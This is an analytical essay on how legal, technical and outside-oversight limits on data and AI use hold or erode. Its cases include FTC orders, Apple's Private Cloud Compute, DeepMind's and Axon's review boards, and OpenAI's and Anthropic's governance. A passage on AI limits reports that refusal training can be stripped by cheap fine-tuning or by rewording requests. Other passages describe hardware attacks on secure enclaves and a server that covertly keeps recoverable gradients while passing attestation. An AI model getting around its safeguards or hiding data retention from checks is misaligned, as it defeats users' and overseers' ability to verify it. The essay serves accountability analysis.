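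The agency writes its own list of routine uses for each set of records and publishes it in a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. To add a use, it must publish a new notice, give the public at least 30 days to comment, and report significant changes to Congress and the White House budget office, but it doesn't need anyone's agreement. Once the new use is in force, the agency can apply it to records it collected years earlier under a narrower notice. A separate exception lets agency staff use records they need for their duties without such a notice.

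So the limit depends on the word "compatible", which American courts have read in different ways. In *Britt v. Naval Investigative Service* (1989), an appeals court required a concrete relationship between the purpose of collecting a record and the purpose of disclosing it. In 1993 the appeals court in Washington, DC, suggested that in ordinary usage a disclosure is compatible so long as it doesn't frustrate the original purpose. That reading would allow almost any disclosure. For example, helping the police find a pensioner doesn't stop the pension being paid.

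Individuals can sue, but they may win nothing. Stanmore Cooper, a pilot with HIV, hid the condition from the aviation authorities but disclosed it to the Social Security Administration when he claimed disability benefits. That agency later shared his records with transport investigators looking for medically unfit pilots. A district court found that the exchange broke the Privacy Act. But Cooper alleged humiliation and distress, and in 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that the act compensates only financial loss.

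### Broken promises as deception

The United States has no general privacy statute for companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), its consumer protection agency, polices companies' promises under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

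The FTC applied both ideas to a changed promise in 2004. Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading course, had told customers that it would not rent their details to others without their consent. It began renting them to marketers in 2003, and only afterwards rewrote its privacy policy to permit this. The FTC called the broken promise deceptive, and said it was unfair to apply the new policy to data customers had provided under the old one. The second charge gives consumers a limited immunity from changed terms. A company may change its terms for future data, but it needs customers' consent to apply a material change to data it already holds.

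Gateway had to give up all $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. A penalty equal to the gain cannot deter anyone by itself, because a company that does not expect to be caught every time still profits on average.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. Instead it obtains an order, which typically lasts 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012, after the FTC alleged that the company had made public some information that users had set as private. The order required Facebook to get users' express consent before overriding their privacy settings. In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the order, partly by misleading users about how much data their friends' apps could collect. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion. That was by far the largest privacy penalty the FTC had obtained, but it was only about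 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue, and the company's shares rose when the figure leaked. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement because they considered it too weak.

An order to delete a model targets the gain from breaking a promise. Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app called Ever, had told users that it would not apply face recognition to their pictures unless they switched it on. For most users, it was on by default and could not be turned off. The company also used millions of faces from users' photos to develop face recognition technology that it sold to businesses. In 2021 the FTC ordered it to delete the models and algorithms it had built with the photos, along with the underlying face data. In the first section's terms, a maker who may have to delete its model risks losing G as well as bearing L.

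Deletion also has limits. By the time of the order, Everalbum said its latest model used none of the app's photos, so the order may have had little effect on the company. Deleting a large general-purpose model over one misused dataset would be so costly that a regulator might well hesitate to order it.

The Everalbum case also offers direct evidence that statutes affect behaviour. From 2018 the company asked users in Illinois, Texas, Washington state and the EU, which all had laws on biometric data, whether they wanted face recognition. Users elsewhere in the United States had the same app and the same promise, but they waited almost another year for that choice.

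In February 2024 FTC staff applied the Gateway principle to AI, warning that a company might break the law if it started training AI on customers' data and disclosed this only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. If the FTC treats published safeguards as promises to consumers, it could extend deception law from data to capabilities. But a subpoena is only a request for evidence, and Section 5 gives no rights to people harmed by an AI system.

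Consumers cannot sue under Section 5 themselves, so they depend on the FTC to enforce it. The agency's priorities change with its leadership. In 2024 it obtained an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The FTC set that order aside in December 2025, under a new administration that wanted fewer burdens on AI.

### Contracts and the people they protect

A contract creates duties too, but normally only the parties can enforce them. Suppose a hospital lets an AI developer process its records on condition that the developer does not train models on them. If the developer breaks the condition, the hospital can sue. The patients usually cannot, even though the condition exists for their benefit. American courts let outsiders sue only if the parties intended to give them that right, and are especially reluctant to find that intent in government contracts.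 In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), a county accused drug companies of charging its clinics more than their agreements with the federal government allowed. The Supreme Court held that the county could not sue on those agreements. A member of the public probably could not enforce the limits in a military AI contract either.

Users have an agreement with the company whose service they use, but it may not help them much. In 2002 the airline JetBlue gave passenger records to a defence contractor for a security study, although its privacy policy ruled out such sharing. A federal court dismissed the passengers' contract claim because they had lost no money. Many companies also reserve the right to change their terms, and send disputes to private arbitration.

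Better drafting can solve part of this. Under Britain's Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, outsiders can enforce a term if the contract expressly says so. The EU's standard clauses for sending personal data abroad already let the people described in the data enforce most of the terms against both the sender and the recipient. The hospital's contract could likewise say that its patients, or a privacy organisation acting for them, may enforce the ban on training. It could also set a sum for each breach, so that patients would not have to prove a financial loss.

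The contract should also stop the parties from dropping the ban without the patients' consent, or the ban will be as easy to cancel as Schelling's bet. The 1999 act limits the parties' freedom to cancel once the outsider has accepted the term or relied on it, but the parties can contract out of that protection.

Few companies will voluntarily give thousands of strangers the right to sue them. The EU's clauses exist because the Commission wrote them and exporters need a lawful way to send data abroad. Third-party rights are therefore most likely to appear where a regulator or a powerful customer insists on them, so contracts supplement statute rather than replace it.

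### Drafting a statute that is hard to erode

Five features address the weaknesses described above:

- a closed list of permitted purposes
- priority over other laws
- criminal penalties for individuals
- a date by which the data must go
- a private right to sue

A closed list of permitted uses takes away the power to decide what is "compatible". The US Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 bars state motor vehicle departments from releasing drivers' personal details except for 14 listed uses. However, the list restricts use only as much as its broadest entry does, and one of the 14 lets any government agency use the details "in carrying out its functions".

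A closed list that does not take priority over other laws can fail even if no one amends it. Singapore's police could obtain contact-tracing data because a general law on criminal procedure already let them demand evidence, and the government's promise did not override that law. A statute can prevent this by stating that its limits apply despite any other law. A later legislature can still repeal such a clause, but it has to do so openly. Several governments tried such clauses during the pandemic, as a later section describes.

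Criminal penalties punish the official who orders the search, whereas an agency pays a fine with public money. The Privacy Act makes it a crime for an official to wilfully disclose records in breach of the act, punishable by a fine of up to $5,000. Prosecutors have rarely used this provision, perhaps because they work for the same government as the officials they would have to charge.

A statute can also set a deletion date. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to destroy fingerprints, face scans and similar data once the data has served its original purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. A camera network or a general-purpose AI model remains useful without old records, so the equivalent would be an expiry date on the permission to operate it.

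The Illinois act is best known for its private right to sue. People can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. The state's supreme court ruled in 2019 that they don't have to prove any harm beyond the violation itself, in a case about a 14-year-old's thumbprint that a theme park had taken for a season pass. Facebook later paid $650 million to settle a class action over face recognition. The right to sue doesn't depend on a regulator's budget or priorities, which may explain why companies resist it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI developers, lets only the state's attorney general seek civil penalties.

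Private suits also have drawbacks. Lawyers may pursue technical violations because damages add up quickly. In 2023 the Illinois court held that each separate scan could count as a violation, and one restaurant chain estimated that this exposed it to up to $17 billion in damages. The legislature responded in 2024 by limiting each person to one recovery. Suing is harder in federal court than in Illinois courts, because the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that people need a concrete injury to sue in federal court, even if Congress has given them a right to damages. This is a serious obstacle in cases of function creep, because someone whose data a company has put to a new use may have no injury to show until much later.

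## The view that limits must be built into the technology

When a company puts someone's data to a new use, years may pass before that person suffers an injury that a court will recognise. Advocates of technical limits would rather make the new use impossible, for example by never collecting the data, so that no promise is needed. A technical barrier does not depend, as a legal duty does, on somebody noticing a breach and acting on it. It also stops people who never made the promise, such as a new owner, a later minister or a thief.

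In the first section's model, a barrier raises c, the cost of the new use. Somebody with the right access can remove most barriers, so it matters who has that access and whether anyone else would see them use it. The methods below run roughly from strongest to weakest.

### Data the operator never has

If San Diego's streetlights had processed their video internally and sent the city only car counts, planners would still have had their traffic data, but the city would have had no video for detectives to request. No later decision could have recovered images the lights never sent. Future images would have been less protected, because a software update could have made the lights start sending them.

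The same reasoning applies to phones. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's description of its cloud system for AI, argues that data held only on users' devices have no central point of attack. Apple could still issue a software update that uploads the data, but researchers can inspect a phone's hardware and software and would have a fair chance of noticing.

Users may find it harder to tell which tasks stay on the device. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered Apple's compiled programs. They found that a Mac running a 2025 version of macOS proofread a text locally but sent the same text to the cloud to summarise it. The system made this choice without telling the user, and no setting kept everything local. A company could therefore keep a promise to process data "on the device where possible" while sending more and more tasks to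 the cloud.

When data must leave a device, end-to-end encryption can keep them from the operator. The sender's device encrypts each message so that only the recipient's device can decrypt it. Apple's iMessage works this way. Apple could still release a version of the app that copies messages before encrypting them. That version would expose future messages and any old ones still on the phone, but others could find the change in the app's code. Governments have demanded such changes, as a later section describes.

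Deletion on a schedule is weaker, because the operator has the data until the deadline and usually controls the timer. San Diego's sensors overwrote their video every five days, but officers could save what they wanted before then. An outsider would also have struggled to tell if the city had changed five days to fifty. Destroying the key to encrypted data is better than relying on someone to delete files. Apple's cloud servers encrypt their data storage with random keys that are never saved and are replaced at every restart, so anything left from before a restart becomes unreadable. This doesn't protect data already copied elsewhere.

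An operator that cannot read encrypted data normally cannot run an AI model on them either. Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review Google's private AI service, and the firm's report, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, considers two ways around this problem. Fully homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stay encrypted. Multi-party computation splits the work among several companies so that none of them sees all the data. Both work for simple tasks such as producing a digital signature, but running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation, so for now a large model in the cloud has to process its users' data unencrypted.

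### Private Cloud Compute, step by step

Confidential computing tries to let a server work on readable data that its owner cannot read. The software runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the processor that administrators cannot look into. Users need some way to know what is running inside, and Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone, shows how this can work:

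1. Apple computes a measurement of all the software in a new release. The measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short string that would come out completely different if anyone changed a single character of the software.
2. Apple enters the measurement in a transparency log, a public record to which it can add entries but from which it cannot remove or alter any without detection. It also publishes the software, at most 90 days later.
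3. When a server starts, its security chip allows only software that Apple has signed. The server then sends the phone a remote attestation, a cryptographic proof of exactly which software it is running.
4. The phone checks the proof and looks for a matching entry in the log. If it finds none, it sends nothing. Otherwise it encrypts the request so that only approved servers can read it.
5. The server answers the request and deletes it.

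Apple also left out tools that most data centres depend on. Engineers cannot log in to a server remotely, even in an emergency, and the servers have no general-purpose logging. A relay run by another company hides each phone's internet address, which makes it hard for anyone to direct one person's requests to a server they have tampered with.

A phone could not download a long log every time it had a question. Logs of this kind therefore usually arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. Take a log with eight entries, A to H. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: the hash of D, the joint hash of A and B, and the joint hash of E to H. The phone already has C, so it can compute

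h(CD) = H(h(C), h(D))

h(ABCD) = H(h(AB), h(CD))

root = H(h(ABCD), h(EFGH))

If the result equals the root the operator signed, C is in the log. A false entry would pass only if somebody found two different inputs with the same hash, which is not feasible with a sound hash function. Eight entries need three hashes because 2³ = 8, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a log of a million entries needs about 20. At 32 bytes each, the proof takes 640 bytes.

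The proof gives little assurance if the operator keeps two trees and shows one to the public and the other to a phone whose user it wants to deceive. Apple forbids this in its rules for certificate logs, which are similar records of websites' security certificates. Observers can catch an operator doing this only by comparing the roots they receive.

Apple could still change its mind and sign a release that keeps users' requests, and phones would accept that release once it was in the log. But the log would permanently record the release, and Apple would have to publish the software or visibly fail to do so. The change would therefore be public, provided that someone reads the software. In the first section's terms, the system raises p, the chance of exposure, at least as much as it raises c.

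That is hard work because Apple publishes only part of the human-readable source code, and outsiders cannot rebuild the finished programs from it to check that they match. Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple's servers skipped a signature check that appears in the published code, and that "one-time" access tokens worked between two and five times. They did not report any leaked requests, but their findings show that a running system can differ from its documentation. Apple does encourage outsiders to examine the system. According to its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, Apple provides tools for running the server software on a Mac and pays up to $1 million for the most serious flaws.

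### Google's and Meta's versions

By 2026 Google and Meta ran similar services. Google's Private AI Compute handles demanding requests from its Pixel phones, and Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users have AI summarise their encrypted messages. The table compares all three, with Google's entries as of November 2025.

| | Apple | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public record of approved software | A log of every release | A list of hashes | A log kept by Cloudflare, an internet company |
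| What outsiders can inspect | All server programs and some source code | The hashes, with code open to chosen auditors | Server programs, for eligible researchers |
| Who approves new software | Apple | Google | Meta |

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) promised to let outside experts inspect the attestations in a future release, but in the first version the phone trusted a key guarded by Google's internal systems. Anderson and colleagues concluded that users' data were well protected against rogue employees and would reach outsiders only if Google "as a whole organization" decided to allow it. That is a serious achievement in security, but it offers less protection against function creep, because the organisation itself usually makes that decision.

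Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) explains that Cloudflare keeps a simple list instead of a Merkle tree and signs each entry. Users therefore rely more on Cloudflare's honesty than on mathematics, although Cloudflare has no use for their messages. Meta keeps its models and their standing instructions private. Trail of Bits' August 2025 audit, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. One was that an old attestation might have been accepted as new. The current design prevents this by including a new number from the phone in each attestation.

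In June 2026 Apple extended its system to Google's data centres, which use Intel processors and Nvidia chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the most sensitive components need proofs from at least two independent manufacturers. Apple's devices still trust only software that Apple has approved.

### Limits on the AI system itself

The methods described so far control who can see data. Keeping a promise about what an AI system will do requires a different kind of technical limit, and the ones available are weaker.

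The most common built-in limit is refusal training, in which a developer trains a model on examples until it declines certain requests. The limit is part of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Users can sometimes get past it by rewording a request, and anyone who can train the model further can remove it. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents.

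Many providers therefore add classifiers, separate models that check requests and replies and block the forbidden ones. In early 2025 Anthropic tested classifiers that screened for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. They reduced the success rate of 10,000 artificial attempts to trick its model from 86% to 4.4%, but increased the cost of running the model by about a quarter.

A classifier works only while the provider is running the model. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run them without the classifier, and the developer cannot recall them. A provider that offers the model only through its own cloud keeps control of both the weights and the classifier, and can also cut off a customer. OpenAI has offered cloud-only access as a safeguard in its military work, which a later section examines.

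Refusal training, classifiers and cloud access mostly stop customers from breaking a provider's rules, but do little to hold the provider to those rules. The provider can loosen a classifier in an afternoon, or switch it off for one favoured customer while everyone else still gets refusals, and the public would not see either change.

Classifiers can also conflict with privacy. A provider whose staff review suspicious conversations has to store them, which creates a new collection of sensitive data that others may want. Meta and Google instead run some of their filters inside the sealed environment. Meta also hides the volume of traffic to its classifiers so that its staff cannot guess the results. However, a filter run this way can block a reply but cannot alert a person to a dangerous user.

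The sealed environment could still help hold the provider to its promises. Meta logs the thresholds for its "integrity checks", so if it loosened them, it would have to add an entry, although the entry is only a hash and would not reveal the new setting. A developer could log its misuse classifiers in the same way, so that customers and campaigners would at least know when the rules had changed.

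### Chips that enforce a commitment

A more ambitious idea is to build the limit into the chips that run AI. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design developed for ARIA, a British government research funder. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor", which would handle everything going in and out of the chip. This processor could sign statements about the chip's work, and its owner could set it to enforce rules. If anybody tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

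For example, a company might bind its chips for two years to a rule against training any model with more than a certain amount of computation. It could prove to a foreign government that the rule was in place without revealing how much computation it had used. Like Schelling's purchasing agent, the company could not lift the rule during those two years, even if it would gain by doing so.

Hardware can count calculations but cannot detect their purpose. As a rough substitute, the design can restrict a model to approved chips, such as those in known civilian data centres. A military user could still log in to a civilian data centre unless a further rule prevented it.

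This was a proposal in April 2025. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but they listed several unsolved technical problems and expected early versions to compromise on security. The enclosure would have to withstand attacks by states, and at the time even ordinary confidential computing did not work across several of Nvidia's AI chips. They wanted development to start as soon as possible so that the technology would be ready when governments needed it.

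### Whoever signs the updates can change the rule

Computers need security updates, so somebody must be able to replace their software, and that person can usually replace the limit too. The proposed AI chips might stop working unless they installed new firmware every three months or so, which would make whoever signed the firmware very powerful. Apple has more control over its limit than it first appears, because the phone's refusal to contact unlogged servers is also part of Apple's software.

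One answer is to require several signatures. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a group of states could jointly control the rules on a chip, and a privacy regulator or a rival company could likewise hold one of the keys to a cloud service. The limit would then depend on an institution as well as technology. The next section considers how well such institutions work.

Another answer is for phones to reject any release until the public has had, say, 30 days to inspect it. But an urgent security fix cannot wait a month, and publishing it early may show attackers the flaw it repairs. Apple and Meta can each delay publishing software for up to about 90 days, and Meta gives undisclosed security fixes as the reason. Designers therefore have to choose between repairing a system quickly and letting people inspect each change before it takes effect. They could reduce the problem by separating security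 fixes from changes to storage or outgoing connections, and delaying only the latter.

### Attacks on the hardware

Confidential computing assumes that a processor can keep secrets from its owner. In 2025 researchers demonstrated three attacks showing that it often cannot. Intel describes the first two, WireTap and Battering RAM. Both used an interposer, a small device that fits between a memory module and its slot, and worked against servers with an older type of memory. The WireTap team then extended its method to current servers in the third attack, TEE.fail, which Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) summarise in a poster of the same name. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment cost less than $1,000 and that the team extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines.

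The attacks exploit a shortcut in how servers encrypt their memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same memory address always produce the same encrypted text until the key changes. An eavesdropper can therefore build a dictionary that matches encrypted text to data. An earlier Intel technology for personal computers protected against such attacks by varying the encryption with every write. Restoring that protection on servers would require new processors.

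A stolen attestation key is worse than a stolen message because whoever holds it can sign a false proof that a server is running approved software. A phone that relied on that proof alone would send the server its data.

The manufacturers do not plan to fix this in existing products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that physical attacks are out of scope, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model" that secure enclaves are supposed to address (Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). *TEE Anchor* points out that guarded data centres are harder to attack. Guards help against intruders, but users who fear function creep are worried about the operator, who employs the guards.

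Cloud companies have added defences of their own. Apple photographs the components of its servers at high resolution before sealing them, and an outside observer monitors the checks made when the servers arrive at the data centre. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident list of the Google machines it uses. Meta publishes a list of authorised processors, which should make a key taken from a chip in a laboratory useless. These measures make cheating harder and increase the number of people who would have to take part, but they cannot rule out cheating by a company that controls both the list and the data centre.

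An operator could also try attacks that need no physical access to the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one that used software alone to extract the secret from which AMD's Milan generation of server chips derives its attestation keys.

### What attestation does not prove

Even perfect hardware would prove only which program is running. In September 2026 Apple introduced Reference Image, a feature that certifies that a photograph came from a real iPhone camera. The phone sends the raw picture to Private Cloud Compute, which has to read it to process it. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) examines whether Apple's published safeguards would rule out a server that secretly learned from the pictures.

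The researchers built a small imitation of the system with two servers, both on the approved list. One resized each photograph and returned it. The other did the same but also kept a gradient, which records how training on the photograph would change a model's weights. Both servers passed every check on 27 photographs and returned identical files. When the researchers took the second server off the list, the stand-in for the phone rejected it, so the checks were working.

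The gradient contained nearly all the information in the picture. A simple artificial neuron multiplies the input x by weights w and adds a constant b. If δ is the effect of the neuron's output on the model's error, the gradient is δx for the weights and δ for the constant. Dividing the first by the second gives the input x. Husain and Nguyen recovered a 64 × 64 version of each photograph almost exactly from about 48 kilobytes of data. The method works this well only for a single picture and a certain type of network, but the result shows that a company can delete every photograph and still be able to recover the pictures from the gradients.

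The experiment does not show that Apple does this. The researchers also assume that the server that learned from the photographs got onto the approved list. In Apple's system, that server's software would be public, and an expert might well find the code that saved the gradient. Their main recommendation is to make that search easier by denying the software permanent storage and outgoing connections unless it needs them. A reviewer could then check a short list of permissions instead of trying to understand everything the program does.

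Permissions cannot control how people use an answer they were entitled to get. Suppose Flock had run its licence-plate searches on sealed servers with perfect attestation. The approved program would still have given a list of places and times to an officer helping immigration agents, just as it would to one looking for a stolen car. Technical limits can stop an operator from looking at the data, but if the operator's customers are entitled to search it, somebody still has to control the reasons for their searches.

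### A model remembers deleted data

Deletion is one of the strongest ways to limit the use of ordinary records, but it comes too late once a company has trained a model on them. In 2020 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted more than 600 passages of training text word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Some contained people's names and contact details, and deleting the original files would not have removed them from the model.

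The reliable way to remove data from a trained model is to train it again without that data, which is very expensive for a large model. A developer can reduce the cost by planning ahead. If it divides the records into 20 groups and trains a separate small model on each, it can remove one person's data by retraining a single model on 5% of the records. But the combined system is usually less accurate, and the largest language models are not built this way.

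Researchers have also looked for ways to make a finished model forget, but a model can seem to have forgotten more than it has. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several of these methods and found that models retained about 21% of what they were supposed to have forgotten. After the team compressed the models by storing their weights less precisely, a routine way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%.

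## The view that outsiders must control changes

Legal and technical limits both leave someone in charge of changing them. A US agency writes its own list of routine uses, and Apple signs its own software releases. People who want outside control think the central mistake is letting those who gain from a new use approve it.

On this view, even staff acting in good faith may see a new use as a continuation of the old one, while an outsider with nothing to gain is more likely to ask whether the people in the data would agree. Outside control is also more flexible than a ban, because the outsider can approve a good idea that nobody foresaw.

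Medical research has worked like this for decades. In the United States, a review board must approve most federally funded studies on people before they begin. University officials cannot overrule the board's refusal, though they can block a study it has approved. The university usually appoints the board, but at least one member must have no other tie to the university.

An outsider's power depends on who appoints them, what they can see, whether they can block a change, and whether the company can dismiss them or rewrite the rule.

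### DeepMind Health's reviewers

DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, began working with the Royal Free hospital trust in 2015. It built an app called Streams that warned doctors and nurses of acute kidney injury, and the trust supplied the records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind promised on its website that the data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services". When it launched its health division in 2016, it invited nine public figures to scrutinise the work.

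These reviewers had unusual freedom. Their chair, the former MP Julian Huppert, recalls in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?* that they signed no confidentiality agreements, had their own budget and could see anything except patients' records. They hired a security firm to examine the app's code and the data centre, then published the results in full, including the flaws it found. They commissioned a legal opinion on DeepMind's agreement with the hospital. But they could only advise, and DeepMind's head of applied AI made the final decision on new members.

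The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) asked what would happen if Alphabet, Google's parent company, told DeepMind Health to do something it had promised not to do, or if a new chief executive dropped the promises. The reviewers recommended entrenching the division's separation from Alphabet. They also asked what "connected" meant, since a breast-screening project was already going to use Google's cloud. In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) cited DeepMind's binding contracts with hospitals but did not take up the separation proposal.

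Five months later DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google. In *Scaling Streams with Google*, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) assured hospitals that they would keep control of patients' data. The move ended the panel. According to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*, DeepMind thought the panel was too focused on Britain to oversee an international business. Huppert notes that neither of the teams that took over the work set up an equivalent.

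Whether this broke the promise depends on its wording. Critics did not show that Google had combined hospital records with people's Google accounts. But ITPro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division* reported that DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had also pledged that patient data would never be linked with Google's "accounts, products or services". Streams was now a Google product, so it is hard to see how Google could run the app and keep that version of the promise.

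The hospitals had the power that the reviewers lacked because they legally controlled the data, so Google needed each of them to sign a new contract. By September 2019, five trusts had agreed. Yeovil District Hospital declined, saying it did not need Streams at the time.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and most US police body cameras, set up an ethics board in 2018. Axon chose the first members, who then helped choose others. Each member received $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each full meeting. Axon promised to consult the board before launching any product that raised ethical concerns, but it did not need the board's approval, and Fortune (2022) wrote that management could ignore the board.

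For a while, Axon followed the advice of its AI Ethics Board. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) concluded that face recognition was too unreliable for body cameras, and that companies should not deploy it there until it was far more accurate and worked equally well across races, sexes and other groups. In a statement quoted by Complex, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, agreed not to sell face matching on the cameras "at this time". The board also persuaded Axon to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media.

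Axon's relationship with its AI ethics board broke down over drones armed with Tasers. In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against even a small trial of them. Soon afterwards a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced a much larger plan to station such drones in schools and other public places and link them to live surveillance cameras. Nine board members resigned four days later, though they had accepted that their role was advisory and Axon had rejected their advice before. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) complained that Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them.

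Axon halted the project the same day (Balsamo, 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone after 9 members of its ethics*). Public embarrassment had stopped the project after the vote failed to. But the members could carry out a threat to resign only once, and by leaving they lost their view of what Axon planned next.

In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. About 50 officers wore the cameras, and software compared the recorded faces with a list of about 7,000 people. Officers did not receive alerts during the trial, because trained staff reviewed the matches later. In an Associated Press story carried by Sentinel Colorado, Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" rather than a product launch, and said the technology had become much more accurate.

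Strictly speaking, Axon had kept its word, because it had ruled out selling the feature only "at this time" and a trial is not a sale. But the company acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle could still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin, so the feature did not clearly meet the board's condition of equal performance. Barry Friedman, the board's former chair, said that Axon should publish its evaluations and that neither police forces nor vendors should decide the question alone.

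Edmonton did have outside public bodies to consult. Alberta's privacy commissioner said the police needed her approval, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. The police replied they only had to send her an assessment of the privacy risks, which she received on the day they announced the trial. Biometric Update later reported that the city's civilian police commission had reviewed the plan in September and raised no objections because it was only a test.

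Axon now has a different advisory body, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. In October 2026, Axon announced a camera with a longer battery life and 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models (Axon 2026). Axon did not mention face recognition in the announcement. In 2019, though, the old board had noted that short battery life made it impossible to scan faces throughout a shift. Longer battery life is weakening that limit.

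### A trustee for Fitbit's data

When Google wanted to buy the fitness tracker maker Fitbit, the European Commission asked for more than the kind of answer Facebook had given about WhatsApp. It approved the purchase in December 2020 on conditions that bind Google for ten years. Google may not use health and fitness data from European users' Fitbit devices for advertising, and must store that data separately from its advertising data. Users can also refuse to let other Google services, such as Maps or YouTube, use the data. The Commission can extend the advertising ban by up to ten more years.

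A monitoring trustee checks that Google complies with the Fitbit merger conditions. In EU merger cases the company normally proposes and pays the trustee, but it needs the Commission's approval to appoint or replace one. The Fitbit trustee can examine Google's records, staff, facilities and technical information. It cannot block a new use directly, but it reports to the Commission, which can fine Google up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for a breach. Google must also apply to the Commission for any change to the conditions.

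Little is known about how well this has worked, because trustees report in confidence. The Commission does not appear to have announced any breach, but the public cannot tell whether Google has kept the data apart for six years or the trustee has missed something. In the same month that the Commission accepted Google's offer, Australia's competition authority rejected a similar one because it did not believe that anyone could effectively monitor and enforce such a promise in Australia.

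The conditions are also narrow. They restrict advertising but do not stop Google from using the data to improve its health products or, with users' permission, other services.

### Control through the board

Outsiders can have a say in who runs the company instead of supervising one dataset. This seems to suit promises about general-purpose AI better, because nobody can list its uses in advance.

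OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its nonprofit board later controlled a profit-making subsidiary. When the company wanted to restructure in 2025, it needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, not to object. Both supervise charitable assets. In October 2025 they accepted the plan on conditions:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
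- On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's safety and security committee can order the company to reduce a risk, and can stop it from releasing a model.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings.
- OpenAI must give Delaware advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

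The committee's veto is stronger than anything DeepMind's or Axon's advisers had. Its independence is doubtful, because at the time of the restructuring seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. The conditions required a second director without a seat on the company's board within a year. The veto covers safety and security, so it might not help if OpenAI broke a promise about something else, such as advertising. If managers hold back models they expect the committee to refuse, it may never have to use its veto, and outsiders could not easily tell it from a committee that approves everything.

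A legal power can fail in practice, as it did at OpenAI. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within five days the board had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a similar role to a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board. Anthropic picked the first trustees, and under the terms it published that year, they choose their own successors. Trustees may not directly hold company stock, according to an October 2026 Fortune article on Anthropic's filing to go public. A single share, which the seven co-founders hold through a company, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost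 everything except the board seats the trust fills.

The trust's power has no end date, but in 2023 Anthropic described a "failsafe" that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The trust's strength therefore depends on how large that majority must be now, and on whether the founders' 50.1% counts towards it. Investors have a reasonable case for a clause like this, since the trustees choose their own successors and could otherwise become impossible to correct.

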